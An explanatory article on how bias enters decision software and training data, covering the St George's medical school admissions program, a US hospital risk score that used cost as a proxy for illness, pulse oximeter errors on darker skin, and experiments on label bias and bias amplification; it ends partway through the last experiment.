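# Unconscious bias in training data and software, and the harm it does in high-stakes decisions

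## How bias gets into decision software: the admissions program at St George's

Decision software scores, ranks or sorts people to help an organisation decide, for example, whom to interview, investigate or treat first. Much of it now uses machine learning, in which a program finds how known facts about people relate to some outcome in a large set of past cases, called training data, and then applies that pattern to new people. Unconscious bias here means a systematic tendency to favour or disfavour a group, which the people responsible neither intend nor notice. It can come from the training data, because biased people made the recorded decisions, or from the choices designers make while building the software.

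Biased decision software can cause serious harm. Recent cases listed in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) include a Dutch system for detecting childcare-benefit fraud, which led to wrongful accusations against low-income and minority families. They also include a program at Austria's public employment service that gave women, older people and disabled people lower scores, and so less access to support.

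From 1982 to 1986, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a computer program to decide which applicants to call for interview. This is one of the earliest well-documented cases of bias in decision software, and one of the simplest. The evidence of how the bias got in is unusually good because an outsider could test the program by changing two answers on a screen, and an official inquiry later examined it.

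### A copy of the selectors

Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean, began writing the program in the 1970s. He was also one of the assessors who read the written applications, which numbered 2,500 a year according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, or 2,000 according to *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988). About three-quarters of applicants were rejected on the written application alone, and about 70 per cent of those who reached an interview received an offer, so most of the selection happened on paper. Franglen hoped that a program would save labour and remove inconsistencies between assessors.

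The method was to study how the assessors graded forms, write rules to reproduce their grades, and adjust the rules until the grades matched. In 1979 the assessors and the program graded the same applicants. Lowry and Macpherson report a 90–95 per cent correlation with the panel's gradings, while IEEE Spectrum reports that the two agreed 90–95 per cent of the time. These measures differ, since two sets of grades can rise and fall together and still put different people above the cutoff. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

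*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, treats the school's earlier admission files as training data. The comparison is partly fair, but the program was not machine learning in today's sense, and Franglen seems to have done by hand the fitting that a learning program does automatically. Both methods share a weakness, because copying one of the selectors' prejudices counts as an improvement if the program is judged by its agreement with them. Lowry and Macpherson saw this at the time, writing that the program had added no bias of its own and was "merely reflecting that already in the system".

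The national application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth and classed each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". According to IEEE Spectrum's account of the inquiry, applicants could lose 15 points for a non-European name alone, and women lost an average of 3 points because of their sex.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer who had worked on discrimination for years, discovered this by accident. Collier had noticed a handwritten number on interviewees' forms and had written four letters to the dean about selection without getting a proper answer. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) describes walking past an open office door in November 1986 and finding an administrator, William Evans, using the program. Collier asked Evans to enter the applicant on the screen as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. When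 Evans changed the entry to female and non-Caucasian, the score rose to 37. Higher scores were worse, so the applicant would get an interview at 19 and a rejection at 37. The program therefore added points, whereas the IEEE Spectrum account has points taken off, but the amounts match, since 15 and 3 add up to the 18-point difference between the two scores.

This evidence is unusually clear because everything else on the form stayed the same, so only sex and supposed origin can explain the difference. The test could not measure how many people the rule had harmed. A fixed penalty changes the outcome only for applicants near the cutoff, since much stronger applicants pass anyway and much weaker ones fail regardless.

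Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, took the matter to the Commission for Racial Equality, which could act against discrimination under Britain's Race Relations Act. The Commission's report, published on 25 February 1988, found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination that may have denied an interview to as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year. That is 3 per cent, a share small enough to go unnoticed in a 90–95 per cent match. Four days after the report, a minister told Parliament that the school accepted that the allegations were proven (Hansard, *St George's Medical School*, 1988). The Commission decided against serving a formal notice on the school, and St George's offered places to three people it had turned down.

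Despite its biased admissions program, St George's had looked better than its neighbours, with non-European names making up 12 per cent of its students, against 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, explains how these figures could mislead. Of the non-Caucasian entrants, 37 per cent had come in through clearing, the late round in which universities fill their remaining places after exam results, against 11 per cent of Caucasians. The non-Caucasian students who entered this way had been passed over in the ordinary round but then got the grades.

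### What "unconscious" means

The bias at St George's was only partly unconscious. Evans had raised concerns in 1984, and a line manager had replied that such matters should stay confidential. When Collier told Franglen that the program was illegal, Franglen answered, "It used to be worse." The school said that it had no idea the program contained a racial element and that nobody had raised the point when the program came up for review. Collier was involved in the dispute and wrote about it more than thirty years later, but IEEE Spectrum also reports that an internal review noticed the rules on name and birthplace, and that Franglen then assured the committee their effect would be marginal. This makes the school's denial hard to accept as it stands. The Commission criticized many of the staff for not knowing what the program contained, and those who did know for failing to report the bias.

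So "unconscious" can apply to different people. An assessor may not notice that a foreign surname lowers the grade they give. A designer may turn that habit into a rule without noticing it, or may see the rule and think it trivial. An administrator may use the score for years without asking what goes into it. None of these people needs to wish the applicants ill, though Collier thought that many of the staff were simply racist and sexist.

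Psychologists have tried to use timed tasks to measure biases that people do not report or do not know they have. The best known is the Implicit Association Test, in which a person sorts faces and words with two keys. The tester compares how fast the person sorts when Black faces share a key with pleasant words and when they share one with unpleasant words. Researchers disagree about whether the result predicts behaviour. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald and colleagues, 2009) pooled 122 research reports and found an average correlation of 0.274 between test results and behaviour, judgements and physiological reactions. People's own statements of their attitudes were better predictors overall (0.361), but the test better predicted behaviour between Black and white people.

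A later study by researchers from opposing camps was less favourable to indirect measures. Axt and colleagues (2026), in *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, tested 2,114 white Americans on laboratory tasks. Self-reports explained about 45 per cent of the variation in discriminatory behaviour, and indirect measures explained about a further 2.5 per cent. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) objects that even this figure relies on two nearly identical versions of the test and on the assumption that their similar method does not itself make their scores agree. Without that assumption, the data no longer clearly separate an implicit attitude from an ordinary one. Gawronski (2019), in *Six Lessons for a Cogent Science of Implicit Bias and Its Criticism*, had already argued that there is no evidence that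 people are unaware of the attitudes behind their implicit biases. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* also points out that a test effect is a difference in response times, not an act of discrimination.

The sceptics seem to be right about the tests. This matters less for software than one might expect, because a program copies decisions, whatever attitudes lay behind them, and researchers can test decisions directly. In *Beyond unconscious bias*, Sanders, Raju and Emmanuel (2025) describe an experiment in British medicine in which Esmail and Everington sent out pairs of equivalent CVs, one under an English name and one under an Asian name, for 23 junior hospital posts. Both candidates were shortlisted for six posts, neither for eleven, and only the one with the English name for the other six. The candidate with the Asian name was never shortlisted alone. The sample is small, but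 a program fitted to shortlists like these would learn to favour English names, whether or not the people who drew up the shortlists knew they were doing so.

### The steps in making a model

Building such a system today takes roughly seven steps, and bias can enter at any of them. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) sorts the problems by the stage at which they arise. It argues that "biased data" is too vague a diagnosis to be useful, because a remedy that works for one problem does nothing for another.

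The builder begins by choosing a target, which is what the model will predict. An organisation seldom has a record of what it really cares about, such as who is a good employee or a good doctor, so it uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Zuiderveen Borgesius, following the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, imagines an employer who counts people as good employees if they are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer, and therefore live further from work, this definition puts them at a disadvantage even if they outperform everyone else in other ways. Franglen's proxy for a promising medical student was the panel's opinion of the application form. Suresh and Guttag use the term "measurement bias" for the error that such proxies introduce.

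Bias can also enter through the training examples. If they include few members of a group, the model's predictions for that group will be poorer, which is called representation bias. Boston used a phone app, Street Bump, to collect data on bad roads from the phones of people driving over them, which risked undercounting potholes in neighbourhoods where fewer people owned smartphones. The city aims to correct for this. Even a perfectly drawn sample can have this problem, because a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population will make up about 5 per cent of the sample, and that may be too few people to learn from.

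Each training example needs a label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict. At St George's the labels were in effect the assessors' gradings. Suresh and Guttag illustrate the difference between biased labels and too few examples. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces, so she collects more pictures of women, and the problem shrinks. A colleague has a model that rates women as poorer job candidates. He also collects more women's records, but nothing changes, because his labels are ratings by people who marked women down, and the new records have the same bias. A label can be biased even when it looks like a plain fact. Doctors are more likely to miss or misdiagnose women's conditions when the symptom is pain that the patient reports, so a recorded diagnosis is a less reliable measure of who has the condition among women than among men.

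The builder also chooses the inputs, which are the facts about each person that the model may use. An American employer who gives weight to degrees from famous, expensive universities may shut out racial groups whose members rarely attend them, even if the employer never considers race.

Training searches for the rule with the smallest total error over all the examples, so the result can suit the majority but fit a minority badly. Suresh and Guttag give the example of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. Its levels differ in complex ways by ethnicity and sex, so a single formula may suit no group well, even if every group is equally represented. They call this aggregation bias. Testing can then miss the fault. In two standard collections of face images, women with dark skin made up 7.4 and 4.4 per cent of the pictures. A program that got one in three of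 those faces wrong would lose less than two and a half percentage points of overall accuracy on either collection, and its makers could still think it excellent.

A trained model usually gives a score, which someone has to turn into a decision. Baumann writes the simplest rule as D = 1 if ŷ > τ, and D = 0 otherwise, where ŷ is the prediction for a person, D is the decision, and τ is the threshold score above which the system flags, matches or selects. The right threshold depends on which mistakes one minds more, so data can't settle it. Suresh and Guttag remark that police may want a predictive system to miss as few high-risk people as possible, while the communities they police may care more about how often it flags someone harmless. A designer who keeps the default threshold is also choosing between these mistakes, probably without knowing it.

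Last, people use the output, sometimes for a purpose its makers didn't intend. Some tools were built to estimate the chance of a future crime, but courts have also used them to help set the length of sentences. People also tend to believe computers. IEEE Spectrum reports that many of the staff at St George's regarded the admissions machine as unquestionable. Applicants who were selected for interview even had the score on their forms in the interview room, as the handwritten number that Collier had seen.

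Bias from different sources can pass through these steps. It may come from the people whose decisions became the data, as it did with the assessors at St George's and, it appears, with Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, which learned from past records to prefer men. It may also come from choices that designers didn't examine, such as Franglen's own decision to make matching the panel the goal. Bias can arise even when the records are accurate and the designers careful, because the world itself is unequal. In 2018 women ran 5 per cent of the 500 largest American companies. An image search for "CEO" that showed 5 per cent women would be accurate, but its users would also learn from it to picture chief executives as men. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias. Better measurement cannot remove it, because the data are already accurate. Somebody has to make a value judgement about whether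 the model should reproduce the world as it is.

### Counting the errors

Anyone who calls a system biased has to say which of its errors they are counting. For example, a hypothetical fraud check might score 100 benefit claimants in each of two groups and flag those who score above a threshold.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 100 | 100 |
| Actual frauds | 50 | 20 |
| Frauds the system flags | 40 | 16 |
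| Honest claimants the system flags | 5 | 8 |
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 5 of 50 = 10% | 8 of 80 = 10% |
| False discovery rate | 5 of 45 = 11% | 8 of 24 = 33% |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted thing is true, here the share who committed fraud. The false positive rate is the share of honest claimants whom the system flags. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged claimants who are honest. The last two are easy to confuse, and they can give opposite impressions of the same system. An honest claimant has a 10 per cent chance of being flagged in either group, which sounds fair. Yet one in nine flagged claimants in group A is innocent, compared with one in three in group B. The system catches 80 per cent of the frauds in both groups, so the whole difference comes from the base rates. Where fraud is rarer, honest people make up more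 of the group, and so more of those flagged.

Raising the threshold would normally spare some honest claimants but let some frauds through, and lowering it would do the reverse. Which errors to count depends on what happens to the people flagged. A fraud check harms the honest people it flags. When a system selects people for something they want, such as an interview, it harms the suitable people it passes over, so one has to count the misses instead.

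A tool is calibrated if a given score means the same probability in every group. In Zuiderveen Borgesius's example, if a tool is calibrated, 80 per cent of the people it gives an 80 per cent chance of committing a crime go on to commit one, among both black and white people. The fraud check above is not calibrated, since a flag means an 89 per cent chance of fraud in group A and a 67 per cent chance in group B. When base rates differ between groups, no realistic system can have both calibration and equal error rates, as the argument over the American risk score COMPAS made clear.

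### Leaving race out

Keeping race and sex out of the data may do little to prevent discrimination. The application form at St George's contained nothing about race, yet the program still discriminated by race. Franglen's program inferred race by an explicit rule that anyone could have read, but a learning program can discriminate by race without any such rule.

Suppose that past selectors gave every non-white applicant 15 penalty points, and that a new model is trained on their scores with birthplace as its only input. Suppose also that 80 per cent of applicants born abroad are non-white, compared with 10 per cent of those born in Britain, and that the groups are otherwise alike. The average penalty is then 12 points for applicants born abroad (80 per cent of 15) and 1.5 for those born in Britain. A model that fits these scores will give applicants born abroad 10.5 more penalty points, even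 though race is not an input. A white applicant born in Kenya is now penalised too, while a non-white applicant born in Leeds avoids most of the penalty. Adding surnames to the inputs helps the model distinguish between these two applicants, so the penalty shifts back towards non-white applicants.

Postcodes work in the same way. For decades American lenders withheld mortgages from districts where mostly Black people lived, a practice that a 1968 law made illegal. Where people of different races still live apart, an address often indicates a person's race. A bank whose model finds more defaults in one postcode may turn down everyone there and believe it has considered only money. American insurance legislators have defined proxy discrimination as intentional. Ruzicka, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *A Foundational Study of Algorithmic Bias*, a paper for the American Academy of Actuaries,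 reply that algorithms have produced it unintentionally, without using any protected characteristic as an input.

Removing the proxies as well would often remove information that the decision legitimately needs. A postcode, for example, may correlate with both race and the risk of default. Barocas and Selbst, whom Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes, conclude that the only sure way to avoid disadvantaging a protected group is to accept less accurate decisions for everyone.

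Leaving race out also prevents anyone from checking for bias. The Commission for Racial Equality therefore recommended that the national application form include a question on racial origin. Lowry and Macpherson thought it ironic that protecting minorities requires identifying them, but agreed that the share of minority students in a school means little unless one also knows their share among the applicants. The admissions bodies began monitoring the race of British applicants in 1990. Until then, Younge writes, no one knew how many black and Asian students the country's universities had.

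## A hospital risk score that used cost to stand for illness

Collier exposed the St George's program by changing two answers on a screen. That test would have found nothing in a commercial risk score widely used in American health care in the 2010s, because race was not one of its inputs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, showed that the score nevertheless rated Black patients the same as healthier white patients. Researchers usually have to guess how commercial software works, but this team could explain the result because they had the score's inputs, its predictions, the label it learned from and the patients' later medical records.

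### The same score, different health

The score helped choose patients for care management programs, which give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems want to give them to the patients who would benefit most. Because benefit is hard to predict for any one person, they assume that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most, and use software to predict need. By industry estimates, such tools scored roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

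At the large academic hospital in the study, the system automatically identified patients for the program if their score was above the 97th percentile. For those above the 55th, it prompted their doctor to consider enrolling them. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, all insured.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. They accounted for 11.9 per cent of the records and 17.7 per cent of those above the automatic cutoff, which on a simple count would make the score look generous to them. But they were also much sicker overall, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2 for white patients, so Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients at equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3 per cent more than the 3.8 among white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure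 readings also showed that Black patients had worse high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score. Their diabetes looked more severe too, though that comparison relies on HbA1c, whose levels also differ by ethnicity for other reasons.

To estimate how many places Black patients lost because of this, the researchers simulated replacing white patients just above the cutoff with Black patients just below it who had more chronic conditions. They continued until the patients on either side of the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a real model would have to predict, so 46.5 per cent is a better measure of the gap than of what a repaired score could achieve.

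### Accurate about cost, wrong about need

The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, to predict the total cost of each patient's care the following year. Cost was the label, used as a proxy for need.

The authors' test for bias is a form of calibration:

E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

R is the score, W and B are white and Black patients, and E[Y] is the average of some outcome Y. The equation holds if white and Black patients with the same score have the same average outcome. It roughly held when the outcome was cost. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, and in the top 5 per cent they averaged $35,541 and $34,059. The equation failed when the outcome was chronic conditions, but anyone who checked the score only against cost, the label it was trained to predict, would have judged it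 fair.

Both results can be true because Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that care costs $5,000 per condition for a white patient and $4,000 for a Black patient. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five would then each have costs of $20,000, and a model that predicted cost correctly would give them the same score. Predicting cost more accurately would not help, because the prediction is already right. Leaving out race does not help either, because the claims data already include the gap in spending.

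Obermeyer and colleagues could not determine exactly why spending differed. Poorer patients can find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, even when they have insurance. Doctors' attitudes and patients' mistrust may matter too. The researchers cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Black patients in the hospital data had lower specialist and surgical costs but higher costs from emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if many got care late.

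Cost was an understandable choice of label. It is easy to find in insurance data, sicker people generally cost more, and saving money was one of the program's aims. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools of this kind, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. But care management saves money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it raises some other costs, such as primary care. So even an insurer concerned only with money had reason to predict something narrower than total cost.

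### Changing the label

The researchers then trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. All three used the same method and left out race, and only the label differed. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table shows how much of each outcome came from the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest, and what share of that group was Black.

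| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models are similarly good at finding expensive or sick patients. The one trained on chronic conditions captures almost as much avoidable cost as the one trained on total cost. Yet switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubles the Black share, from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent. A designer who compared the labels on accuracy alone could have chosen any of them without noticing this difference.

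A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy for illness. A patient has to see a doctor before an illness enters the record, so people with poor access to care may be sicker than their records show. If that applied to Black patients here, the new label would still understate their needs.

Doctors who saw the scores corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent who would have been if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

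The researchers contacted the score's maker after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. When the paper came out in October 2019, they were still working on a better label and hoped to put it into a later version of the product. The researchers were not paid for this work.

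Correcting the score required no new statistical method, and the authors conclude that label bias is fixable. But the correction did require people who knew what the program was for and had health records to compare with the bills. Label bias is harder to correct when every available record has the same fault.

### When the instrument is biased

Medical data can be biased even when they come from a measuring device. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and uses light to estimate the blood's oxygen level. According to Scimex's *At-home blood oxygen monitoring devices less accurate on people with darker skin*, a normal reading for most people is 95 to 100 per cent, and doctors generally treat readings below 90–92 per cent as needing attention. Skin pigment can absorb some of the light, and the device more often reads too high in darker-skinned patients.

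A blood sample from an artery gives the true oxygen level. At the University of Michigan Hospital, from January to the end of July 2020, staff often took such a sample within ten minutes of an oximeter reading. When the oximeter showed 92 to 96 per cent, which looks acceptable, the true level was below 88 per cent in 88 of 749 readings for Black patients (11.7 per cent) and 99 of 2,778 for white patients (3.6 per cent). In older data from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the rates were 17.0 per cent for Black patients and 6.2 per cent for white patients. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found the same tendency on general wards in American veterans' hospitals, so it is not confined to the very ill.

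An error of two or three points can matter because treatment often depends on a threshold. Suppose a ward gives oxygen when the reading falls below 92, and two patients have a true level of 90. If the device reads one point too high for one patient and three points too high for the other, the readings are 91 and 93, and only the first patient gets oxygen. As with the penalty points at St George's, the error changes the outcome only for people near the cutoff. Many hospital patients may be near it, because staff commonly adjust a patient's oxygen supply until the reading is acceptable. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* cites a finding that a target of 92 per cent reliably indicated enough oxygen in white patients, while Black patients needed a target of 95.

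The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, and it varies between devices. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 903 critically ill adults in 24 intensive care units, using five fingertip models that England's health service had given to COVID patients for use at home. According to a summary by epocrates, a reference service for doctors, readings above 94 per cent when the true level was 92 or less were up to 35 percentage points more common in patients with darker skin. False alarms were rarer in those patients. The Intensive Care Society's *NIHR pulse oximetry study* (2026) notes that people with lighter skin were more likely to get treatment they didn't need, and describes the average differences as small.

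Another large study, commissioned by the US Food and Drug Administration, reportedly contradicted earlier findings, according to a January 2026 summary by KFF Health News, *Results From Study On Pulse Oximeters And Skin Tone Add To Confusion*. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that patients whose low oxygen went undetected had worse outcomes, but judged the studies too few and too different to settle how far this harms some racial groups more than others. On balance, the bias looks real for many devices, and a hospital would need to know whether the model it uses is biased.

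### From the finger to the model

Models trained on hospital records learn from oximeter readings. Whether a model can correct for faulty readings depends on whether they are used as an input or as the label. If they are only an input, and the label is something reliable such as death within thirty days, a model that also has information about race can learn that a reading of 94 is more worrying in a Black patient. A model without that information can't make the correction, so this is another case where leaving race out may do harm. If the label comes from the oximeter, even a model with information about race has no correct label to learn from.

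Sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly weakens or stops during sleep, shows how this can happen. Sleep clinics often grade its severity with an oximeter, which measures blood oxygen. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports a study by Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, that identified breathing events from both blood oxygen and airflow. The oxygen-based method found roughly 20 per cent fewer events in Black participants than in white ones. A model trained on these grades would learn to rate the same illness as milder in Black patients. It would still do well when tested against other patients' grades, because those have the same error. Other parts of the record, including care notes written by language models, can also introduce bias.

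Device rules are changing slowly. In 2013 the FDA recommended, but did not require, that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. The trade magazine Sleep Review reports an analysis of the summaries the agency publishes when it clears a device. Only 25 per cent of summaries since 2016 contained at least one of 17 terms for race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1 per cent before the recommendation. Some makers may have run tests that their summaries don't mention, but a buyer could not tell from the summary.

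In January 2025 the FDA proposed fuller testing in a draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). The draft is marked "not for implementation", and even a final version would not bind manufacturers. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the FDA device centre's plan for the year to September 2026, lists the subject under "Under Construction", its heading for guidance the agency intends to develop as resources permit, and not on either of its two priority lists.

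The international standard has moved further. ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), published in April, calls for more test participants and a more even spread of skin pigmentation. It also lowers the permitted error, which testers calculate by squaring the difference between each reading and the true value, averaging the squares and taking the square root:

error = √( Σ (reading − true value)² / n )

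A single figure like this can hide a fault that affects a small share of participants. If a device is wrong by 1.5 points in 85 readings from people with light skin, and by 4 points in 15 readings from people with dark skin, the overall error is only 2.1 points. The new edition therefore also requires manufacturers to determine how much bias differs between levels of pigmentation. ISO standards are voluntary unless a regulator or buyer requires them.

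### Are missing groups the main problem?

The hospital score's bias was just as present in the company's records of 3.7 million patients, so a group missing from the data does not explain it. More Black patients with the same gap in spending would only have given the model more examples of that gap. People often blame missing groups for biased software, and this partly fits the oximeter, whose original developers worked with people who were not racially diverse.

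Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested the common explanation by deliberately damaging training data. They used seven datasets, one of them twice with different groups, for a total of eight settings. The tasks included predicting income, reoffending and credit risk from tables of data, and recognising disease in chest X-rays and photographs of skin. In each setting they compared a historically advantaged group with a disadvantaged one. They tested every model on an undamaged sample.

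Their main measure was the gap in true positive rates. The true positive rate is the share of people with the positive outcome, such as being a good credit risk or having a disease, whom the model correctly identifies. A gap of 0.10 means this share is 10 percentage points lower in the disadvantaged group.

To test underrepresentation, the authors removed 20, 80 or 100 per cent of the disadvantaged group from the training data. To test label bias, they changed 20, 80 or 100 per cent of that group's positive labels to negative. The results below are averages over ten runs. The tabular results come from logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and the image results come from neural networks.

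| Setting | Gap with original data | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels flipped | All positive labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Income, by marital status | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Violent crime rate of an area, by race | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
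| Employment, by race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Credit risk, by age | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Skin conditions, by skin tone | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Removing four-fifths of the group never changed the gap by more than 0.03. Removing the whole group clearly widened the gap in only two settings, income by sex and chest X-rays. Wrong labels did far more damage. In the income data, flipping a fifth of women's positive labels produced the same gap as removing all the women.

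The effect of leaving people out of the data is mild, probably because the same facts predict the outcome in much the same way for both groups. If a model learns from data on men that education goes with higher income, that pattern also holds for women. But a model trained on false labels learns that women with the same education earn less than they actually do.

To learn this, the model has to infer who belongs to the group from proxies among its other inputs. Ceccon and colleagues measured how well those inputs predicted group membership, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sex scored 0.93 in the income data and 0.998 in the chest X-rays. Race scored only 0.68 in the employment data, where even flipping every positive label barely widened the gap. When they removed the strongest proxies one at a time from the income data, biased labels had less and less effect on the gap.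 False labels for the disadvantaged group still caused errors in the employment data, but they lowered the true positive rate of the advantaged group too, much as a white applicant born in Kenya would share the penalty in the birthplace example.

The paper also suggests that when labels are slightly biased, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of training, but the evidence for this is weaker. With a fifth of the labels flipped, leaving the group out reduced the gap in six of the eight settings, but in five of those six the reduction was smaller than the variation between runs.

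The label bias was also artificial. Real label bias is seldom a clean flip that always goes against one group, and a fifth of all positive labels is more than a slight amount. The "untouched" test data are random samples of the original datasets and may also contain label bias. The reoffending data, for example, come from a justice system that does not police everyone equally. The study also considered only two groups at a time, and five of its seven datasets were tables. Missing groups may matter more where the input data really do differ between groups, as in face recognition, or where a measure such as HbA1c means different things in different groups.

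Ceccon and colleagues warn against using the results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They advise using scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged groups for testing first, because a test can't reveal how a model fails people who aren't included in it. They also recommend that developers find and compare several possible labels before choosing one, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the hospital's bills and diagnoses.

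## How a small bias grows: an experiment on faces and a simulation of promotion

Ceccon and colleagues falsified at least a fifth of a group's positive labels. Biases in real decisions are often much smaller, but a model can exaggerate even a slight bias in its training data, an effect researchers call bias amplification. Organisations can then increase the bias further by setting strict cutoffs or by judging the same people many times.

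In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed how bias can be amplified. Fifty people each looked at 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second per array, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The researchers had made the faces by blending sad and happy photographs in 50 steps, so they knew the correct answer for every array. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53.08 per cent of the time.

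The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, half of which were more sad. The network answered "more sad" 65.33 per cent of the time. Networks with other designs gave similar results.

### Why the model leaned further than the people

To find the cause, Glickman and Sharot retrained the network on other sets of labels. In the table, the lean is the percentage of "more sad" answers minus 50, and accuracy is agreement with the correct answers.

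| Training labels | Accuracy of labels | Lean of labels | Accuracy of model | Lean of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 96% | 1 |
| Correct answers, 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 | 94% | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 66% | 15 |
| Random answers with a slight lean | 50% | 3 | 50% | 50 |

The last row is the easiest to explain. Training rewards a model for making as few errors as possible on its labels. If p(x) is the share of inputs like x that carry the label "more sad", the model makes the fewest errors by following a simple rule:

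answer "more sad" if p(x) > 0.5, and "more happy" otherwise

When the labels are random, they are unrelated to the faces, so p(x) is 0.53 for every array and the rule always gives the answer "more sad". That answer disagrees with 47 per cent of the labels. A model that matched the bias in the labels, by answering "more sad" at random 53 per cent of the time, would disagree with 49.8 per cent. The model therefore gains accuracy by increasing the bias from 53 to 100 per cent.

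Clear inputs prevent this. In the second row, the researchers switched 3 per cent of all labels, which is 6 per cent of the labels on happy arrays. The other 94 per cent of happy arrays were labelled correctly, so a perfect learner would have answered "more happy" for all happy arrays and shown no bias. The actual network reproduced the 3-point bias but did not increase it.

The participants' answers fall between these cases. Their accuracy and their lean towards "sad" imply that they called about 66 per cent of the sad arrays sad, and 40 per cent of the happy ones. The network trained on their answers did so for about 81 and 49 per cent. Many arrays were probably close to the borderline, where people were nearly guessing but chose "sad" slightly more often, and the network learned to call such arrays sad consistently. The network was also slightly more accurate than the participants, at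 66 per cent against 63, so a developer who compared only accuracy would have preferred it.

The same rule that applies to a preference for calling faces sad also applies to prejudice against a group. Suppose recruiters choose between pairs of equally good candidates, one man and one woman, and pick the man 53 times in 100. A model trained on those choices can tell the two apart only by sex, or a proxy for it, so it makes the fewest errors by always picking the man. If one candidate is clearly better and the recruiters nearly always choose that person, the model learns to do the same. It also can't favour men if nothing in its inputs reveals a candidate's sex, as Ceccon and colleagues found with race in the employment data.

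A calibrated model would give the man in each pair a 53 per cent chance of being chosen, which accurately reflects a near-tie. The threshold of 0.5 turns this into choosing the man 100 per cent of the time. An employer who looked at the probability and drew lots in close cases would avoid this.

### People who worked with the biased model

Glickman and Sharot next tested whether the network's bias would spread to people. Fifty new participants first judged arrays on their own and called 49.9 per cent of them more sad. They then judged 300 more. After each answer, they saw the network's answer and could change their own. They did so in 32.72 per cent of the cases where the two disagreed.

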